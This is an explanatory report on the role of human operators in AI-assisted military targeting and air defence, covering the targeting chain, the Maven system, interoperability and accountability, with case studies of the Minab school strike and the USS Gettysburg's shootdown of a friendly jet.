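# The Human Operator in AI-Enabled Military Systems: Performance, Interoperability and Accountability

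## What operators do in AI-enabled military systems

Military AI systems connect sensors, networks and machine learning models to human operators. The models pick out objects in images, sort radar contacts, rank possible targets and propose ways to strike them. Operators check, approve, redirect or stop the models' outputs. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US intelligence and targeting platform that the software company Palantir supplies and NATO allies also use. According to Defense One (2026), its three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

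An operator works directly with an AI-enabled military system. They read its displays, check its outputs, and guide, approve or stop its actions. A commander has the authority to order or approve the use of force, and often relies on what operators report. How much either can do depends on their place in the process, which is easiest to see by following a single object through it.

### From detection to action

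US forces divide the work of choosing and striking targets into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), gives the inputs and outputs of each step. For example, the object found might be a truck under some trees that may be carrying a missile launcher.

The targeting chain starts with a sensor, such as a drone's camera. A person can change where the camera points, how long it stays there and which other sensor to use for a second look. Much of this is decided before anyone has detected a target, because the search follows a commander's priorities and a plan marking the areas where targets are likely to appear. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions commanders against tasking sensors with no idea of what they might collect. That is a sensible way to save sensor time,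 but it also means that a launcher outside the marked areas may never be detected, and nobody later in the chain can correct the omission.

A network then carries the sensor's report to other units over data links such as Link 16, a radio network that aircraft, ships and ground units use to exchange target information. Separate reports of one object should become a single track, the record a combat system keeps of that object's position, movement and identity. Operators can merge two tracks that describe the same truck, correct an identity or hold back a doubtful report. If the sensors lose the truck, operators will probably have to fix its position again, and perhaps search for it from scratch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. CSIS reports that by 2024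 the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources.

Next, the model processes an image and outputs a label and a location, usually with a score. In Maven, the detection appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The operator can accept or reject the label but does not change the model itself. Long before the operator's shift begins, developers have chosen the training images and someone has set the minimum score a detection must reach to be displayed.

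The display combines each detection with data from other sources. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and electronic communications into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. This step also partly sets the order in which analysts look at targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain such software in *AI Decision Support Systems* with a scenario in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. Analysts may be able to re-sort the list or open the underlying image, but they may never look at a truck ranked fortieth. The ranking has already shaped the decision before any person takes part in it, which is the memo's main concern.

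The operator now has to judge what the truck is. Under the joint doctrine, a new detection has five possible outcomes. It may confirm a planned target, become a potential target for quick action, go to the slower planning process, stay under observation, or be dropped and in some cases added to the list of things that forces must not strike. The fix step should yield a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. Air Force doctrine divides identification into whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is, and, where possible, what whoever controls it intends to do. A model that labels vehicles in pictures helps mostly with type. The other judgements rest on different evidence, and an operator who reads "launcher" as "hostile launcher" has added a judgement the model did not supply. Once satisfied,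 the operator can nominate the truck, which means proposing it as a target for review.

Staff review the nomination before it reaches the commander. They check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when the military may use force), estimate the collateral damage and work out which weapons could reach it. The commander can then approve or refuse the strike, or change the weapon or the timing. If the expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria, the commander must refer the decision to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Software also supports these decisions. When the target in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario prepares to move, an analyst asks the system for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its damage estimate.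 The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

An order then goes to the crew of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it. They keep checking the target's identity and can break off the attack until release. Whether they can still stop it after that depends on the weapon. This part of the chain is getting shorter. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company that an operator can approve a target and the software will then connect sensor to weapon. The approval then replaces the separate chances to intervene that once came between approval and firing.

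Assessment is the last step in the chain. The system uses new images to produce a first damage estimate, sometimes with a recommendation to strike again. People can dispute the estimate and correct the record. The initial check establishes whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, but it may not show whether the target was correctly identified, because a burnt-out truck may look much the same whether or not it carried a launcher.

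The steps do not always happen in this order, and the same person or system may carry out more than one. Staff can work on several at once, and a single armed drone can carry out all six against a target.

### Who decides, and when

"Operator" and "commander" describe what people do at a given moment, and one person can do both jobs. Under US Air Force doctrine, the air commander delegates the authority to engage to the crews flying planned missions. A pilot can attack a planned target on that authority but may need clearance from a controller, on another aircraft or on the ground, to attack a target that appears during the flight. For certain sensitive targets, the authority is held above the joint force commander. The air commander's staff, subordinate commands and the crews share responsibility for following the rules of engagement.

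The US Department of Defense's summary of its policy on autonomous weapons likewise lists people who authorise a weapon's use, people who direct its use and people who operate the weapon. The policy defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Read strictly, this definition excludes the analyst who accepted the yellow box around the truck.

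The analyst was using an AI decision-support system, which is software that uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Usage varies a good deal, and Just Security criticises writers for routinely conflating several related terms. In practice, the two systems differ in when the operator makes the last decision. With decision support, the operator decides after the system has proposed a particular target, whereas with an autonomous weapon the operator decides earlier, when activating it, and that decision covers targets that no one has yet seen.

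Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives two examples. The first is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. The commander has authorised using the gun to protect the ship, and the operator decides when to use automatic fire. The second is a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to search for its target after launch. It has no radio link, so it cannot be called back. A commander still authorises the force and an operator still fires the missile, but neither chooses the particular aircraft it hits.

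### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion usually sorts these arrangements by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in action. The phrase is old. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The definitions most people now use for weapons come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons:

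- **In the loop:** the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while a person oversees it and can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects targets and fires with no human input or interaction.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are adequate shorthand for where the human acts, but they describe the operator's job poorly, partly because they depend on which loop is meant. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* adds that human involvement can shift during an operation. The operator of a Phalanx, for example, moves from in the loop to on it by turning a switch.

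The labels also leave out how much time the operator has to intervene. C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2013), says its operator has half a second to veto an engagement. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. These are defensive guns aimed at munitions, and Human Rights Watch accepts that they seem to pose less danger to civilians than offensive weapons would. Still, an operator can press a button in half a second but can hardly judge whether a veto is warranted. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the person nominally on the loop is in effect out of it.

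The labels also do not describe what the person knows or has the authority to do. The usual definition of "in the loop" covers both someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, with no other information, and an analyst with an hour, three sensors and a legal adviser. An analyst who can reject a target's label but needs a superior's consent to take the target off the list has less authority than one who can stop the strike outright. DiNapoli also objects that focusing on the loop hides the people who designed, tested and bought the system.

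DiNapoli and Horowitz both want the US military to drop the phrase, but they disagree about what should replace it. DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control". According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36 coined that term in 2013 and tied it to adequate contextual information, a positive action by an operator, and accountability. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy, prefers "human judgment" because, he argues, "control" implies more supervision than many ordinary guided weapons receive. He has a point about missiles already in flight, but his argument is weaker for decision support, where a person still stands between the recommendation and the strike, and where we can ask what that person knew, how long they had and what they were free to refuse.

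### Working with allied forces

The operator's data, orders or weapon may come from another country. Interoperability is the ability of different forces to act together. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability* (2025) gives the example of a Norwegian radar, a German air defence unit and a Dutch command post that have to function as one. NATO divides interoperability into three dimensions.

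The technical dimension of interoperability concerns equipment. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Polish early-warning radar that produces data a German missile defence system cannot recognise. Allied troops may then take heavy casualties from missiles that the radar had detected. It also notes that units in the field often name this dimension as the hardest.

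The procedural dimension covers doctrine, procedures and terminology. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) records a reservation by Italy, which holds that positive identification belongs to the mission phase only in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late to plan for. An Italian officer and a colleague from another member state could therefore see the same planned target on the same screen and disagree about when its identity must be confirmed.

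Human interoperability depends on language, trust, training and a shared understanding of roles. Two units cannot fight side by side, however good their data link, if their members lack enough common English or French to pass on critical information. Deni and colleagues also mention a less visible difficulty, which is whether and how subordinates can raise concerns about an order. This may matter more than vocabulary to an operator who doubts a nomination from a foreign headquarters.

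NATO grades the result on four levels.

| Level | Name | What the forces can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not interoperable | They cannot operate together. |
| 1 | Deconflicted | They share an area and a goal, but barriers keep their interaction limited. |
| 2 | Compatible | They operate together with similar or complementary procedures; no remaining barrier is prohibitive. |
| 3 | Integrated | They operate together without barriers, on common networks, with common procedures and language. |

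A higher level of interoperability is not always worth the effort. Level 1 may be enough for disaster relief in a low-threat area. An air defence network that has to pass a track across two borders before a missile lands needs a much higher level, though tools for measuring a network's interoperability remain patchy.

### Answering for what the system does

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it, and an operator can be accountable in more than one way. The force enforces organisational accountability through inquiries and measures such as removal from a post. Courts and courts martial enforce legal accountability. Public accountability is owed to citizens, legislatures and the people harmed, who need an account they can examine for themselves.

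DiNapoli describes how two investigations explained the same collision at sea differently. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* struck a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The accident involved automation but no machine learning. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The Navy later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer, who was responsible for training on the navigation system, with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency that publishes its findings, found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the backup mode the crew were using, another station on the bridge could take over the steering unilaterally. Control moved to another station by accident, and the crew lost track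 of who had the helm. According to the press report that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system has faced any known consequences.

In a multinational headquarters, the same person is responsible for both interoperability and accountability. Before a Dutch command post can direct German interceptors onto a Norwegian track, an operator there must accept data from a sensor they do not control, perhaps processed by a model from a third country, and pass it on fast enough to be useful. If the track turns out to be an airliner, an inquiry, a court and the public may each ask that operator why they believed the data. The alliance needs operators to accept one another's information readily, but anyone who must answer for the result also needs grounds to question that information, and the time and standing to do so. It is unclear how far one person can meet both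 demands.

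## Checking sensor data and target records

The operator could judge the truck under the trees from live images because someone had only just found it. Many targets that a force strikes on the first day of a war are fixed sites, such as bases and depots, which analysts listed years earlier. For these, the operator starts with a stored record and must check whether it is still accurate.

### How a target record forms and ages

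A record begins with sensor data, often a satellite image. An analyst studies the image alongside other intelligence, decides what the site is, and enters its location and classification in a database. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, supplies these entries to the command that will fight the war, and officers there turn them into coordinates for a weapon. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes thousands of people gathering intelligence and studying satellite photographs to build target lists ahead of possible conflicts. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list that has grown over decades.

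The next user mostly receives the analyst's conclusion, for instance "naval facility". The record's provenance is its history, including the source of the image, its date and any later edits. Without it, an operator cannot tell whether a judgement was made last week or fifteen years ago.

A building's use can change, but its entry in a target database stays the same until someone edits it. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site also cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. An analyst can therefore record a change at a site without affecting the target list. The problem is older than machine learning. The US reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999,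 according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

### What verification takes

US doctrine requires officers to check a target's existing classification before relying on it. Just Security reads the joint targeting publication as requiring current data and a review of intelligence from all sources. Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share that responsibility with the DIA. In practice, though, several of them may just read the same entry. A military lawyer who reviews a site listed as a naval base will rightly find that a naval base is a lawful target under the law of war, but that review will not reveal that the site is now a school.

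The operator therefore has to check the entry against other evidence. The operator should start with the date of the image behind the classification, since staff can review an entry every year without anyone looking at the site. If the image is old, the operator needs a new one and should compare the two. A walled compound next to a naval base looks like part of the base unless an older image shows that the wall is new.

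A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two databases that took their label from the same image count as one source. The operator also has to look specifically for signs of civilian use, which may be in places a targeting analyst would not otherwise search, such as a website or a business directory.

Operators can misread current sensor data if they have already decided what it shows. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white car by drone for about eight hours, mistakenly believing that its driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation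 bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch.

### The school in Minab

In the southern Iranian city of Minab, by contrast, the data itself was out of date. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the city's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said the air strikes began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted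 two missiles. Fragments at the site matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, among the countries in this war, only the United States appears to have.

Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figure as 156. Iranian state media reported 168. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives that number as the total, but CNN reports 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

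The school building was once military. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and that the school now had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school was easy to find online, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

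None of this reached the target record. The DIA's entry still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command used that entry to produce the strike coordinates, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry who spoke to the New York Times (2026). The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but flagged it in a digital tool with no link to the target database. It adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

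The error may have come from an outdated label rather than outdated imagery, which is the usual explanation. The *New York Times* put the age of the images at seven years, which would date them to about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. If so, the image on file already showed a separate site. A limit on the age of images would not have caught the outdated label, because that required someone to look at the image again and check what the building was.

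The review before the strike should have been another chance to catch the error. Albergotti's sources said that people normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send any with an anomaly for a closer check by computer vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that check at Minab. Because the software examines a site only after a person becomes suspicious of it, it offers little protection against a mistake that nobody suspects.

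### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that commanders had received warnings about the data before the Minab school strike. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets has built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays the CNN report. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had learned that the intelligence behind the Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", saying commanders did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war. Analysts could not update all the information in time.

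All three sources are anonymous, and Central Command did not answer The New Arab's request for comment. But the sources' account fits that of a US official who, defending the Pentagon, told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

If the account is right, the alerts worked as their designers intended but did not protect anyone. Acting on an alert meant ordering a new image, waiting for an analyst to read it, and keeping the site off the target list in the meantime. The commanders had the authority to do this but put speed first. A lower-ranking analyst might have had stronger doubts but, without the authority to hold back a target, could only have sent the same warning up again.

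The alerts also gave commanders little to go on. They concerned the age of the intelligence, which the law professor Adil Haque points out was more than a decade old for many of the targets. Similar warnings probably covered much of the list, and nothing in them would have singled out the school. This makes the decision easier to understand but does not make it a good one, because a list with many outdated entries is likely to contain several wrong ones. Waiting risked letting ships and crews leave a base, but the buildings at Minab would still have been there the next day. Commanders could have begun with the targets whose records were current and added the others as analysts cleared them.

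### Whether AI played a part

The evidence so far suggests that people made the original error, although critics blamed AI within days. It is still unclear whether the Maven targeting system then passed the error on.

Officials said early on that AI was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who maintain the target lists. They said the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. In this account, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab target was a fixed site on an old list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

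Bloomberg later published a different account from people involved in the internal review, which EconoTimes summarises. Military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to compile proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

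These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since both trace the error to a record that people had failed to correct. They differ only on what happened next. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to know this because they took part in the review, while Albergotti was writing in March, less than three weeks after the strike. Petraeus was giving his own assessment, and even if he is right, that does not settle the disagreement, because a person always makes the final decision with a decision-support system, and Bloomberg's sources were describing how much that person relied on the software.

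A model that ranks targets relies entirely on the data it receives. If the record labels a school as a naval facility, the model will treat it as one. Staff will then see the site on a computed list of recommendations, where the label may look better supported than it is. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool "laundered" the old error in this way. Staff are also less likely to notice an odd entry when they spend minutes on a list rather than hours. Albergotti is probably right that software could have found the school, but only if someone had set it to look for evidence against the record.

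Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after the February strike on a school in Iran, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws partly on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes do not prove that the software was at fault in February, since they would have been sensible anyway. Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so when it flags a probable school, a person still has to change the entry or the next user will receive the same wrong label. The new flags, like the old alerts, are useful only if the person who sees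 them can stop to consider them.

### The investigation

A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. US forces normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that they finished the first two at Minab within a week and that the results indicated the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage as of early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official said an independent inquiry had replaced it and the two could not happen at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed.

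A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted its findings in April. Central Command then held on to them because, the official said, the failures needed further examination. It also limited access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources objected that commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used this material to avoid similar mistakes.

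In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes nearby. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. In September the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, as one would expect if the missiles were aimed at coordinates taken from an incorrect record. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *Reasonable Grounds to Believe US Committed War Crimes in Iran*). The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

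Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publishing the findings until after the midterm elections in November. When EconoTimes reviewed the case on 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a publication date.

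## Keeping a shared picture over military networks

A fixed site like the school at Minab can be mislabelled for years before anyone acts on the label, but an aircraft track becomes inaccurate much faster. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so air defence operators need data that is only seconds old. Much of it comes from sensors on other ships and aircraft, which operators can seldom check themselves, so they have to trust the network that connects them.

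### How separate sensors build one picture

A track usually begins with a radar, which sends out pulses and uses each echo to measure the direction and distance of whatever reflected it. A single echo could come from a wave or a flock of birds. When several echoes in a row fit the path of one moving object, the ship's combat system opens a track, numbers it and calculates the object's course and speed. It also predicts where the object will be next. If no new echo arrives, the system moves the track along the predicted path for a while before deleting it, so its symbol can keep moving across the screen after the radar has lost the object.

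Link 16 then shares the track. The network divides time into slots of less than a hundredth of a second, and each unit transmits in its own slots while the others listen. Normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it, which limits duplicates. Each unit also reports its position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. For a ship's operators, this message is some of the best evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because it does not depend on the ship's radar.

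A ship may now have three records of the same jet: its own radar track, another ship's track and the jet's report of its position. Software compares the reports' height, position, course and speed, and merges those that differ by less than set limits. If the limits are too tight, small errors make one jet appear as two, and if they are too loose, the software merges two aircraft flying close together. Even a one-degree error in a radar's bearing misplaces an object 100 kilometres away by about 1.7 kilometres. Many US warships also use Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares the radar measurements themselves so that every ship can calculate the same track from all of them.

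Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps operators label a track. The ship sends a coded radio signal, a transponder on the aircraft sends a coded reply, and software attaches the reply to the track at that position. Mode 5, the newest military version, uses encryption. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. Operators therefore also consider the aircraft's speed, height and route, and whether they were expecting an aircraft, before they change "unknown" to "friendly" or "hostile".

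### What a fault looks like on the screen

When a link drops, tracks from other units stop updating and eventually disappear. A ship's radar may still detect a friendly jet, but the messages that marked it as friendly no longer arrive. If the radar loses the jet and finds it again, the system opens a new track with no identity. An operator who hasn't noticed the outage sees an unidentified aircraft appear at close range. Beyond the radar's range, the screen looks empty whether or not anything is there.

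A duplicated track makes one aircraft appear as two. The operator might see a friendly symbol and, a kilometre or two behind it, an unknown contact on the same course at the same speed. This could be one jet plotted twice, or a jet with an intruder behind it. A controller can ask the pilot to turn, and if both symbols turn, there is probably only one aircraft.

A stale IFF reply is one that stays on the display although no newer reply has come in. Its mark may remain at a spot a friendly jet has left, leaving the jet itself without a friendly mark, which can lead a ship to fire on its own side. The mark may also be close enough to another object for the software to attach it to the wrong track, which can let an attacker through.

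These faults are dangerous because each resembles an ordinary event, and operators cannot tell the difference unless the display also shows the state of the equipment.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser was responsible for air defence in the strike group of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, connects radar, displays and missiles and automates much of the work of tracking and engaging targets. The Navy released its investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025.

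The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, which affected tracking, identification and network management, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online. Link 16 failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators as saying that operators described stale IFF replies, missing Mode 5 replies, and IFF data that did not match up with CEC. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives an average of 11 breakdowns a day in the identification systems, without saying whose count it was. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece that predates the findings,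 claims that CEC was completely out of action and that the ship had failed to report it. The published extracts do not confirm this.

The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days beforehand and took no part in planning the first strikes on Yemen. As a result, the operators in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat, did not properly understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

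According to Air Force Times, the strikes began at about 5 pm GMT on 21 December, and Link 16 was down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. A US official told TWZ that the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

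Several problems coincided as the jets came back to land. The watch changed in the combat information centre, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that might have filled the gap, had radar trouble. Operators on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. When two more jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, the operators took them for cruise missiles.

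The cruiser fired two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm. The crew of the first jet, which was returning from a refuelling mission, saw a missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

Elsewhere in the strike group, a screen already showed the contact's correct identity. At 11.25 the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the strike group's operations, still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

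The three-hour Link 16 outage cannot fully explain the mistake, because the link had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired. Investigators pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. A recently restored link may be more dangerous than one that is plainly down, because operators stop compensating for the outage while some of the link's data is still missing or wrong.

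### What the investigators concluded

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports, and said action at several levels could have prevented it. Operators across the strike group had enough information and time to stop the engagement but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, even a senior one, is making a mistake. The admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet. Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other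 mishaps from Truman CSG*.

The investigation also led the Navy to a technical fault in IFF interoperability that no captain could have fixed alone. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

The captain bears some responsibility despite the bad software, because members of the crew knew that IFF was unreliable and jets were bound to return to the carrier after a strike. An unknown contact near the carrier should have prompted a call to find out who was still in the air. His best defence is that people who held some of the "available" information never passed it to him. The investigators partly accepted this, writing that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him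 and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group, including the state of its equipment.

The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is less balanced, blaming poor training, backup and cohesion without mentioning the equipment. The captain left the ship about a month after the shootdown, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published what it did.

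Aegis is an automated combat system, and the published findings do not involve machine learning. The case bears on AI because people acted on what a computer displayed without knowing that the data behind it was faulty. A model ranking threats from the same tracks would have received data showing two unidentified objects heading for the carrier during an attack. It might well have put them near the top of its list, and retraining it would not have restored the missing IFF replies.

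Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Navy's fixes would prevent a similar accident. On 4 December 2026 the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz to what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Friendly fire had already brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait early in the Iran war. The F-16 investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not said whether a data link or IFF failed.

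### Who must report the network's condition

An operator deciding whether an unknown contact is hostile needs to know how old the track is and which sensor it came from. They also need to know whether Link 16 is up, whether its position reports are getting through, and which parts of the sky the radar is not covering. An IFF status light may not be enough, because a system can be on and still lose replies. A better test is to interrogate a friendly aircraft whose position the crew already knows. If that aircraft does not show up as friendly, the unknown contact's failure to reply is very weak evidence that it is hostile.

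The display can show some of this itself, for instance by marking old replies as old and distinguishing "no reply" from "IFF faulty". People have to supply the rest. Technicians should report a fault to the watch supervisor as well as to whoever will repair it, and the outgoing watch should tell the incoming one what is broken and which aircraft are still out. On the *Gettysburg*, that handover was probably the easiest chance to prevent the shootdown. The captain must report the faults to the strike group, whose other ships may be able to check an identity. The group's staff must send every ship the plan for the jets' return, and the fleet must warn all its crews when it learns that a fault on one ship affects the others.

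These reports also matter for accountability. An older study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that decision makers want information of a minimum quality before they accept accountability for the outcome. A captain can insist on that minimum only if someone reports when the data falls below it.

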